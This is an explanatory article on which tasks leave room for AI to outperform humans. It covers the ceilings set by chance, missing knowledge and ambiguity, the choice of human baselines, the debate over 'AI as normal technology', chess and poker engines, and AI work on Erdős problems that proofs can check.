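# Which human tasks allow superhuman performance, and which are limited by chance, missing knowledge or ambiguity

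## What it means to exceed human performance

In artificial intelligence, superhuman performance means doing better than the best humans in a particular comparison, on a particular measure. Chess programs passed the best human players decades ago and are now far stronger than any living player. Many people expect AI to match and then surpass experts in other work too. Others doubt that much improvement beyond the experts is possible. A good election forecaster may already be close to the best possible accuracy, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. A medical researcher may lack facts that reasoning alone cannot supply, and readers may disagree about whether a novel is good.

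The *ceiling* of a task is the best score any method could reach with specified information and computing power, under a specified definition of success. Changing any of these can change the ceiling. The *human baseline* is the human performance that an AI has to beat, and *headroom* is the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

### A worked example

A hypothetical test lists 100 small companies, half of which will close within a year, and the player has to say which. Guessing scores 50% on average. Every player sees the same accounts, and a perfect reading of them gives the right answer for 80 companies. For the other 20, the accounts point to the wrong answer because of later events, such as a fire that destroys a healthy firm's warehouse or a huge order that saves a failing one. The ceiling is therefore 80%, and the best human scores 75%.

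The best human already has 25 of the 30 points between guessing and the ceiling. The remaining 5 points are the headroom, the most that any intelligence can add while working from the same accounts. The 20 points above the ceiling are *irreducible error*, the error that remains for a perfect reasoner with the same information.

Now suppose that bank records become available and settle the question for a random half of the companies. The ceiling rises to 90%, the average of 100% on that half and 80% on the other. An AI that has the records could beat a human who lacks them by 15 points. If the human has the records too, her score rises to 87.5%, leaving 2.5 points of headroom, half the previous amount. Scores alone don't show whether an advantage comes from better data or better reasoning, but anyone who obtains the data can copy the first kind of advantage.

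Whether more evidence raises the ceiling can depend on how performance is measured. If the player gets a second indicator instead of the bank records, independent of the accounts and also right 80% of the time, the two will agree on 68 companies in 100 and be right about 64 of them. On the other 32 they disagree, so the player can only guess, which adds another 16 right answers. The total is 80, the same as with the accounts alone. However, the second indicator does improve the best attainable Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes (counted as 0 or 1), so lower is better. The score falls from 0.16 to about 0.12 because the forecaster can be more confident when the indicators agree and less confident when they disagree.

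### Which humans, and how many of them

Suppose an AI scores 77% on the company test, the best individual scores 75%, and a team of analysts who pool their judgements scores 78%. The AI is superhuman compared with individuals but not with the team, so calling it "superhuman" without naming the comparison leaves out important information.

In real results too, whether an AI exceeds human performance depends on which humans it is compared with. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranked three AI coding agents among the 29 teams of a data-science competition, and they came 9th, 10th and 11th. The agents scored well above the median participant (0.510 overall for the best agent, against 0.156) but well below the top human teams, which beat them in every subject area. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that competition, and the ranks are probably out of date, but the result would still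 depend on the choice of human comparison group.

Researchers compare AI with very different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the AI. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR used professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about which experiments to run, sets a higher baseline, the best human attempt at each task. Its 24 experts were each paid to read up on their field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They could use an AI to write their code, but not to design experiments or interpret results.

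How good the "best human attempt" is depends partly on how many people tried. At least two experts attempted each *TasteVal* task. If skill follows a bell curve, the better of two people will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a million nearly 5. An AI can therefore beat the best human in a small study and still do worse than someone who didn't take part.

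*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that researchers can underestimate people, just as they can underestimate models, by giving them too little time, the wrong tools or no reason to try hard. An unpaid expert with a 20-minute limit and no internet access is a weak baseline.

Even a comparison with a well-chosen baseline reduces ability to a single number, though ability is usually uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. They expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within one subject. Such a system can score higher on average than every expert and still fail on cases that a novice would get right. Whether that counts as exceeding human performance depends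 on how serious the failures are.

### What holds a ceiling down

Some tasks supply all the necessary information, and the difficulty lies in working through it. In chess, the rules and the position on the board determine the best move, but finding it can take more calculation than anyone can do. Better computers and search methods ease this computational limit, and machines outperform people by the largest margins on tasks of this kind.

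When an outcome depends on chance, as with the fire in the warehouse, the available information does not settle it, and more calculation does not help. Missing knowledge also leaves a reasoner without enough evidence, but somebody could get the missing facts by observation or experiment. For example, a new drug either damages the liver or does not, but reasoning from existing data may not show which.

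Errors in an answer key limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly, but they don't limit its skill. If a tenth of the recorded answers to a yes-or-no test are wrong, a perfect reasoner scores 90%. A system that scores 95% has probably learned some of the key's mistakes.

When a task is ambiguous, it is hard to say where the ceiling on performance is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of choosing a product by its price, safety, sustainability, elegance and other criteria. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, nobody can say exactly how elegant the product is, or whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Without agreed weights, there is no single best option for a machine to calculate. A ceiling exists only once someone has chosen the judges or the weights, and it depends on that choice.

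Finally, success at some tasks depends partly on other people. A negotiator succeeds only if the other side agrees, and a teacher only if the student learns. If 30 out of 100 listeners would not change their minds whatever anyone told them, no speaker can persuade more than 70% of that audience.

### The argument that most work is unlike chess

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument that most human work leaves little room to exceed human performance. The two computer scientists accept that AI capabilities will likely increase indefinitely, but argue that this will rarely produce a gap like the one between computers and people in chess.

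Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans today differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

The next claim is that games are a misleading guide to most work. People have important limitations, above all speed, which matters greatly in chess. A human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program suggests. But most work, according to this argument, needs neither rapid sequences of calculation nor fast reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

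Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining premise is that irreducible error is high in many areas, including some central to hopes and fears about AI, because the phenomena are random. They think human performance in these areas is already close to the limit, and they conclude that AI can "blow past" human performance in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

They make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that these predictions are somewhat imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor, well-known human weaknesses, such as badly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

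The premise about speed is the easiest to dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list other human handicaps, including a very limited working memory and how quickly people lose facts and skills. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, add that engineers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, which is impossible with a person. They also give an example from outside games, counting AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman in its domain. Some of these advantages do come down to speed, since a person with a good library and several thousand years could read what a language model has read. Tools also make up part of the difference, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Still, speed accounts for all of these advantages only if the word is defined very broadly.

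The premise about error matters more, and it contains two claims that are easy to confuse: that irreducible error is high for elections or companies, and that people perform near the limit. In the company test, irreducible error is 20 points, so the ceiling is 80%. The best human would be near that ceiling with a score of 75%, but not with 60%. Showing that people are near the limit for elections would require an estimate of the ceiling, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer a prediction instead.

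### The replies

Scott Alexander, a physician and blogger, gives the fullest published reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a group he belongs to that expects much faster progress. He agrees that some error is irreducible, but he sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, and he denies that there is a single human level. The best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world, and better tools and methods then raise the record further.

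He illustrates this with the history of forecasting. He suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters (people with some of the best records measured in forecasting tournaments) by 2010, and at unassisted teams of superforecasters by 2020. Each limit would have been too low. He adds that evolution put no particular pressure on people to achieve the lowest possible Brier score, so it would be odd if they had happened to reach it.

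Alexander also disputes the claim that intelligence has no single scale, citing a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a 40-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is still larger than both. This argument works when the difference is very large, but it does not help much with an AI that leads the best analyst by two points on one test, which is closer to what people are arguing about in forecasting.

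Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They had never meant that irreducible error is a fixed number. Better polling improves election forecasts, as does training people to use the polls, and AI may improve both sides of the comparison. They had also rejected a biological notion of human ability from the start, so an argument about evolution on the African savanna does not apply to their position. They claim that forecasting lacks the computational structure of chess, and that trained teams with fairly simple software can extract almost all the information in the data.

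They concede that the ceiling moves but maintain that the headroom stays small. This is a better position than the one Alexander attacked, though his history still weakens it somewhat. Pundits and superforecasters worked largely from the same public information. If careful selection of people and better ways of combining their forecasts produced large gains without much new data, then forecasters in 1980 were some distance below the ceiling of their own day, even if they believed otherwise. It does not follow that today's best teams are too, because the gains have to stop somewhere and we can't tell where from past records.

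Alexander treats the question as open. In July 2026, when he judged the best bots and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had thought about this prediction longer than any other by Narayanan and Kapoor and had not found a decisive refutation. If AI forecasting plateaus at the level of the top humans, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving past that level, he would expect the same in other skills. He thinks two years should be enough to tell.

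One might hope to settle such questions from first principles. Genewein and colleagues list six fundamental limits that would bind any AI, however advanced.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | How fast information can travel, how fast a computer can run, how much a given space can store, and how little energy computation can use |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough, on weather, organisms, economies or societies, run at the world's own pace |
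| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to make |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement bound what anyone can predict or steer |
| Complexity theory | Some problems demand impractical amounts of calculation |
| Logic | No program can answer every well-formed question, and some truths have no proof within a given system |

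The list comes with a warning that it does not readily show whether a concrete capability is possible, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. One reason is that many results in complexity theory describe the worst case, while approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computing. Another is that some limits are too far beyond current performance to matter. The speed of light limits a forecaster, for example, but it does not affect whether she can improve from 75% to 79% on the company test. Finding the limits that matter in practice requires studying the particular task.

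### How the baseline can settle the matter in advance

Suppose an AI scores 79% on the company test, where the best unaided human scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%. The AI is superhuman by 4 percentage points compared with the unaided human. If that person can use the same AI, she can copy its answers, so she scores at least 79% if she uses it sensibly, and the AI no longer has a lead. When the baseline is people using that same AI, an AI can exceed human performance only if its users make its answers worse.

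So Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that AI is not more intelligent than people acting with its help is close to true by definition, and no benchmark result could count against it. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion could be proved wrong, because they compare AI with trained humans whom it could outperform, though the forecasters also have simple automated tools.

Whether AI is compared with people working alone or with people using AI also matters for controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, keeping it under control is much easier. That seems right when the people contribute something themselves, but it is much less clear when they match the AI only by copying it, as a chess player does by playing an engine's moves.

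The DeepMind report runs into the same difficulty. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. "ASI", artificial superintelligence, has to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. But they point out that a large enough group of experts could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it. They rule this out by limiting the experts to the technology of 2010. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should need perhaps a tenth of that time or less. The date is arbitrary, but fixing it keeps the baseline from shifting as technology improves.

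Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a system as superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, chess engines already meet this condition. Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside, partly because it could be much harder to meet if people with AI help can still improve the results far into the superhuman range.

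Researchers can measure how much people currently add when they work with AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build other AI agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task with an AI coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and compared them with an automated agent using the same model. The agent trailed the better human attempt on most tasks, and on three it did no better than either person, though neither side was consistently ahead overall. The comparison favors the people by setting the better of two human attempts against an average of three agent runs, but it also favors the agent by counting only its successful runs. Two people per task are too few to show much about the best humans, but the results do suggest that on this kind of work, with that model, a person was still doing more than passing on the AI's answers.

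## Chess, Go and other games: limits of computation

The rules of chess are completely known and leave no doubt about who won. Both players see every piece, and no dice or hidden cards affect the result. A move tried on a second board or in a computer's memory therefore leads to exactly the same position as it would in the real game.

Irreducible error is therefore zero, and with unlimited computing power the ceiling is perfect play. People fall far short of it because the possible sequences of moves multiply so quickly. If every position offers 30 legal moves, there are 900 possible sequences after one move by each side and 729 million after three moves each. A strong player uses patterns learned from experience to pick a few promising moves, and calculates only those.

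Humans are at a large disadvantage to computers in chess, but a smaller one than in arithmetic. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) points out that a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, while no chess program can do a lifetime of human work on chess in a second. Newman thinks this is because chess partly rewards judging patterns, which brains do fairly well. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 custom-built chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, winning two games, drawing three and losing one. A free program on a laptop is now much stronger.

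Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because playing much better is not computationally difficult. That is true with today's hardware and methods, but they took researchers about half a century to develop.

### How programs choose a move

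A chess program, or engine, generates every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply, and so on, which produces a branching tree of positions. It can't follow most branches to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and gives each position there a number that estimates who is winning. It then works backwards, taking the highest number on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's, because a good opponent will choose whatever is worst for the engine. Programmers call this rule minimax.

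Suppose the engine is choosing between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +0.5 and +1, and the replies to B lead to −1 and +3. Assuming the opponent picks the reply that is worse for the engine, A is worth +0.5 and B is worth −1, so the engine plays A, even though B could lead to the best position of the four. Once the engine knows that A is worth +0.5 and that one reply to B leads to −1, it can ignore the other reply, because B is already worse. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer. If the engine always examines the best moves first, the 729 million sequences shrink to about 54,000. Modern engines also skip moves that look bad, which is riskier but lets them search deeper. Stockfish 18, a free engine, can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, according to its developers.

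The other ingredient is the evaluation, the number the engine gives to the position at the end of each branch. Programmers used to write the evaluation by hand, with points for each piece and small bonuses for things like a safe king. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, designed so that each move changes only part of the calculation. When the new version played the old one in pairs of games, swapping colours for the second game, it typically won at least ten times as many pairs as it lost. A better evaluation can replace some of the search, since an engine that judges a position correctly doesn't have to look as far beyond it.

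Go, where players surround territory on a board with 361 points, depends even more on evaluation. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, so two moves by each side produce nearly 4 billion sequences, compared with 810,000 in chess. Counting stones is also a poor way to judge who is ahead. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program, solved this problem through self-play. It starts with only the rules and a neural network that, for any position, produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses these numbers to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone. The program plays whole games against itself and stores the positions, the moves the search rated best and the results. Training then adjusts the network to predict both those moves and the results. The improved network makes the next search stronger,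 and the cycle repeats.

The same method produced AlphaZero, which beat the Stockfish of its day at chess. Since then the two approaches have merged. Stockfish 19, the newest version, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned through self-play.

Self-play works because the rules settle the result of every game, so a computer can produce as many correctly labeled examples as it has time for. This is harder outside games, except where a computer can check the answers, as in parts of mathematics and software. Strong average play also does not guarantee that a program plays well in every situation. Superhuman Go programs have had weaknesses that opponents could exploit.

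### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which rises when a player scores better than the system predicted and falls when she scores worse. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than her opponent's has an expected score per game of

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

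Carlsen was rated 2804 in December 2026 and was the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). His highest rating was 2882, in May 2014, according to ChessStats' *Carlsen, Magnus*. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games in May 2026. That is 988 points above Carlsen's 2804, which gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.997 per game. At that rate, Carlsen would draw roughly one game in 150 and lose the rest.

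The subtraction is only a rough guide because Elo differences are meaningful only between players in the same pool, who compete directly or through shared opponents. If CCRL added 500 points to every engine's rating, its predictions for games between engines would stay the same. Top engines hardly ever play rated games against people, so few results link the engine and human scales.

Engine ratings also vary with the list and the method of calculation. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, but 3829 in Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces. rebel13.nl (2021) found that engines had gained 585 points since 2006 on CCRL's list, but 778 on another list that used different statistical software.

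Another way to express the gap is to handicap the engine until the sides are even. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would be level with the human champion if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds. The estimate wasn't the result of a match, but it doesn't depend on joining two rating scales. Later versions of Stockfish are considerably stronger.

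### Grandmasters against perfect play

An engine's rating measures how far it is ahead of people but not how far either is from perfect play. Perfect play is known for positions with only a few pieces left, because programmers have calculated the result of every such position and stored it in a *tablebase*. They work backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. They repeat this step until they can't mark any more positions as won or lost, and the rest are draws.

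Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to judge human moves. They collected about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and about a million games by top tournament players, and kept every position with six or fewer pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost for the player to move, since no move there could be a blunder by this definition. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

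They measured the difficulty of a position by its *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A person who moved at random would blunder at this rate. The real rates roughly fit a model in which amateurs are 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and top players 100 times as likely. When half the legal moves are blunders, the model gives an error rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38% and 8%.

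On easy positions, the best humans are close to perfect, which leaves very little room for improvement on any single move. But small errors add up over a whole game. A player who errs on 1% of moves has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one error in 40 moves, if the errors are independent, and one error may be enough to lose to an opponent who never errs. The endgame figures don't apply directly to the middlegame, but the arithmetic helps explain how a player can choose well on nearly every move and still have almost no chance against an engine.

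The study's main finding was that the difficulty of a position predicts errors much better than the skill of the player. In a sample of amateur moves, half of them blunders, predictions based on difficulty were 75% accurate, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. Neither rating nor time improved the prediction once difficulty was included. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions in which stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones.

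Skill still matters, since a player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200. But error rates also depend heavily on which positions are tested. Grandmasters would look nearly perfect on a set of easy positions, so the results couldn't show that an engine is better.

Judging people against perfect play also ignores how much calculation it requires. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) therefore compares people, move by move, with an engine of about their own strength. This comes closer to measuring how well someone with limited powers of calculation could have played.

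### Where the ceiling shows

Programmers cannot extend tablebases to the whole of chess. By 2016 the tables for seven pieces took more than a hundred terabytes, and a game starts with 32. Checkers is small enough to solve. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta used tables for positions with up to ten pieces and a search forward from the start to prove that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program that follows their proof can't lose, and no future program can guarantee a better result.

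It could still win more often against people, because some moves that keep the draw leave an opponent with many ways to go wrong and others leave hardly any. The best score against fallible opponents depends on who they are, even though the best result a player can guarantee is fixed.

No such proof exists for chess, where the clearest sign of a ceiling is how often strong engines draw. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports a January 2026 test in which a new version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other strong engines, winning 33%, losing 5% and drawing 62%. Across CCRL's list of fast games, which includes many much weaker programs, 46% of games were draws. Both figures depend on the openings used, since testers can make draws less common by choosing openings that give one side a slight advantage.

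Frequent draws keep rating differences small. A contributor to *The Stockfish ELO problem*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, mentions a run in which Stockfish 15 drew 91.7% of its games and lost none. Its average score of 0.54 puts it only 29 Elo points above its opponents. If most experts are right that perfect chess is a draw, ratings must have an upper limit. A perfect player that beat today's best engine in a fifth of their games and drew the rest would be only 70 points stronger, and no player could be stronger than that. A commenter on *Why I'm sceptical of foom*, a post about rapid AI progress, argues against the idea of an engine rated a million on the grounds that perfect players would always draw with each other.

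Draws also help to explain why engines gain fewer Elo points from each doubling of computing power in longer games. Suppose that in quick games an engine with twice the time wins 20%, loses 5% and draws the rest, which makes it about 53 points stronger. If in slow games it wins 4% and loses 1%, the lead is only 10 points, even though it still wins four games for each loss. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, another forum discussion, a contributor says that the gain no longer shrinks when testers count only wins and losses. If so, more calculation still finds better moves in longer games, but these moves change the result less often.

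Chess engines still do not play perfectly. Stockfish's developers say that each of its last two versions gained up to about 45 rating points on the one before. Engines have particular trouble with fortresses, defensive positions that an opponent with more pieces cannot break into. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a drawn position that the engine scored as winning because of a couple of extra pawns. The developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions.

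### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An ordinary chessboard has only one size, so theorists study a generalised chess on *n* by *n* boards with correspondingly more pieces. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in this game is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with their size. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under one common version of its rules.

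It follows that no method can solve every position on every board in time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. This has been proven, unlike many statements in complexity theory that most experts believe. The difference is enormous on large boards. If each additional row doubled the work, going from 8 rows to 28 would multiply it by about a million.

Engines overtook people anyway. The 1981 theorem did not rule out machines much better than grandmasters, for three reasons. First, it describes what happens as the board grows, so strictly speaking it has no bearing on the 8-by-8 game, which a large enough table would solve. Second, it concerns the worst case, and a method can fail on some positions yet handle nearly all of those that players reach. Third, it concerns exact answers, while an engine only has to play better than its opponent.

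### Poker and Stratego

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and there may be no single best move. Someone who bets only with strong hands gives them away, so good players also bluff with some weak ones. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of a game with no single best move. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anybody, and no strategy can guarantee more than that. Against someone who always plays rock, she could win every round by playing paper, but an opponent who noticed could then beat her by switching to scissors.

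Every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has such a guaranteed average, called the value of the game. When both players use strategies that secure it, neither can do better by changing only her own strategy, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A player cannot guarantee herself more than the value, but she can win more from a weak opponent.

Poker programs approach the equilibrium through a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each round, the program calculates how much better each alternative would have done at each decision. In later rounds it more often chooses the alternatives that would have done best, and over many rounds its average strategy gets closer to an equilibrium.

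*AI Performance on Human Tasks* covers poker results from 2015 to 2019. In 2015 the University of Alberta's Cepheus essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes. The same year, Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico played professionals at no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet. The professionals won more chips, but the match counted as a statistical tie. Claudico's successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017, and in 2019 Pluribus beat professionals at a table of six. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so the upper limit on performance is less clear.

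The tie in the Claudico match shows how much luck can obscure differences in skill. Suppose the better player wins an average of 0.05 betting units a hand, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 units. Over 1,000 hands she expects to win 50 units, but the standard deviation of the total is 316, so she finishes ahead only about 56% of the time. Expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of hands, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so after 100,000 hands she is ahead about 94% of the time. A real advantage in poker can therefore take tens of thousands of hands to show, whereas a few dozen games of chess are enough to reveal a large difference in strength.

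Computers took longer to reach the top human level at Stratego because each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, far more information than is hidden in a hand of poker. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on a leading internet site in 2022, and in 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported that a much cheaper program had clearly beaten one of the best human players.

### People working with engines

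For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person with an engine could beat an engine alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and at comparing suggestions from several engines.

The engines were much weaker then. To improve on an engine today, a player has to overrule it in the rare cases where it is wrong and otherwise follow it. Under normal time limits this seems close to hopeless, so Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a human partner adds almost nothing.

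Correspondence chess gives people a better chance, because its international federation allows engines and players have days for each move. They can choose the opening, decide where to spend computing time and step through a line to look for a fortress. In the example above, the engine's evaluation changed to a draw after the players stepped through its recommended moves. But players in recent world championship finals have drawn the great majority of their games, so even when a person finds a better move, it rarely changes the result.

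## Mathematics and software: answers that can be checked

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 works. Many tasks in mathematics and programming likewise have answers that are much easier to check than to find. For these tasks, as in chess, a computer can decide whether an attempt succeeded without asking a person. If a mathematical statement has a proof, the axioms contain everything needed to reach it, and the difficulty is finding the proof.

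### How a checker trains a model

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes both the statement and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Programmers check ordinary software with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. When the aim is speed, they time the program and test that the faster version still gives the right output.

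Suppose a developer has a model make 64 attempts at a problem, and 3 of them pass the check. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like those 3 more likely, and in the next round perhaps 8 pass. This is reinforcement learning, and developers repeat it over many problems. If all 64 attempts fail, a pass-or-fail check doesn't show which came closest, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves some of the time. Self-play provides these automatically in chess, because the opponent is always about as strong as the program. In mathematics, people have to write the problems or use software to translate existing ones into Lean. A contributor to the Lean community (2025) chat archive compared training on such translated problems to AlphaZero's approach to Go.

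### What repetition is worth

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. A checker that can pick out a correct attempt therefore raises the system's success rate from 0.1% to about 99%. Without a checker, an attempt chosen at random is right 0.1% of the time, no better than a single attempt. Submitting the most common answer doesn't help much either, because only about five attempts will be right, and any wrong answer that the model gives six times would outnumber them.

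An unreliable checker is far less useful than a perfect one. Suppose about 5 attempts at a problem are correct and 5,000 are wrong. A checker that passes every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones will pass about 5 correct attempts and 50 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the attempts that pass are correct.

The formula can also mislead when *p* is an average over many problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in a hundred on 10% of attempts and never solves the other 99. Its average success rate is 0.1%. For 5,000 attempts at each problem, the formula gives about 99 solved problems, but the model would solve only one.

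### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute, with answers that a program can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI score on it was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected Tier 4 in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43.

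The mathematicians who wrote these problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score can't show that a system is better than they are. Solving an open problem can show that a system is better than everyone who has tried it, a group that can range from hardly anyone to hundreds of specialists.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test of 68 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each made one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

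Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Counting all attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed, and the whole exercise cost over $220,000. Success depended much more on the problem than on luck, since Astra solved two of the problems every time. But most of the unsolved problems got only two to five attempts each, too few to distinguish a problem Astra would solve 1% of the time from one it would never solve. At a 1% success rate, it would take about 460 attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one solution.

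The requirement to write everything in Lean also lowers scores. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library.

People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

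### The October manuscripts and what outsiders have confirmed

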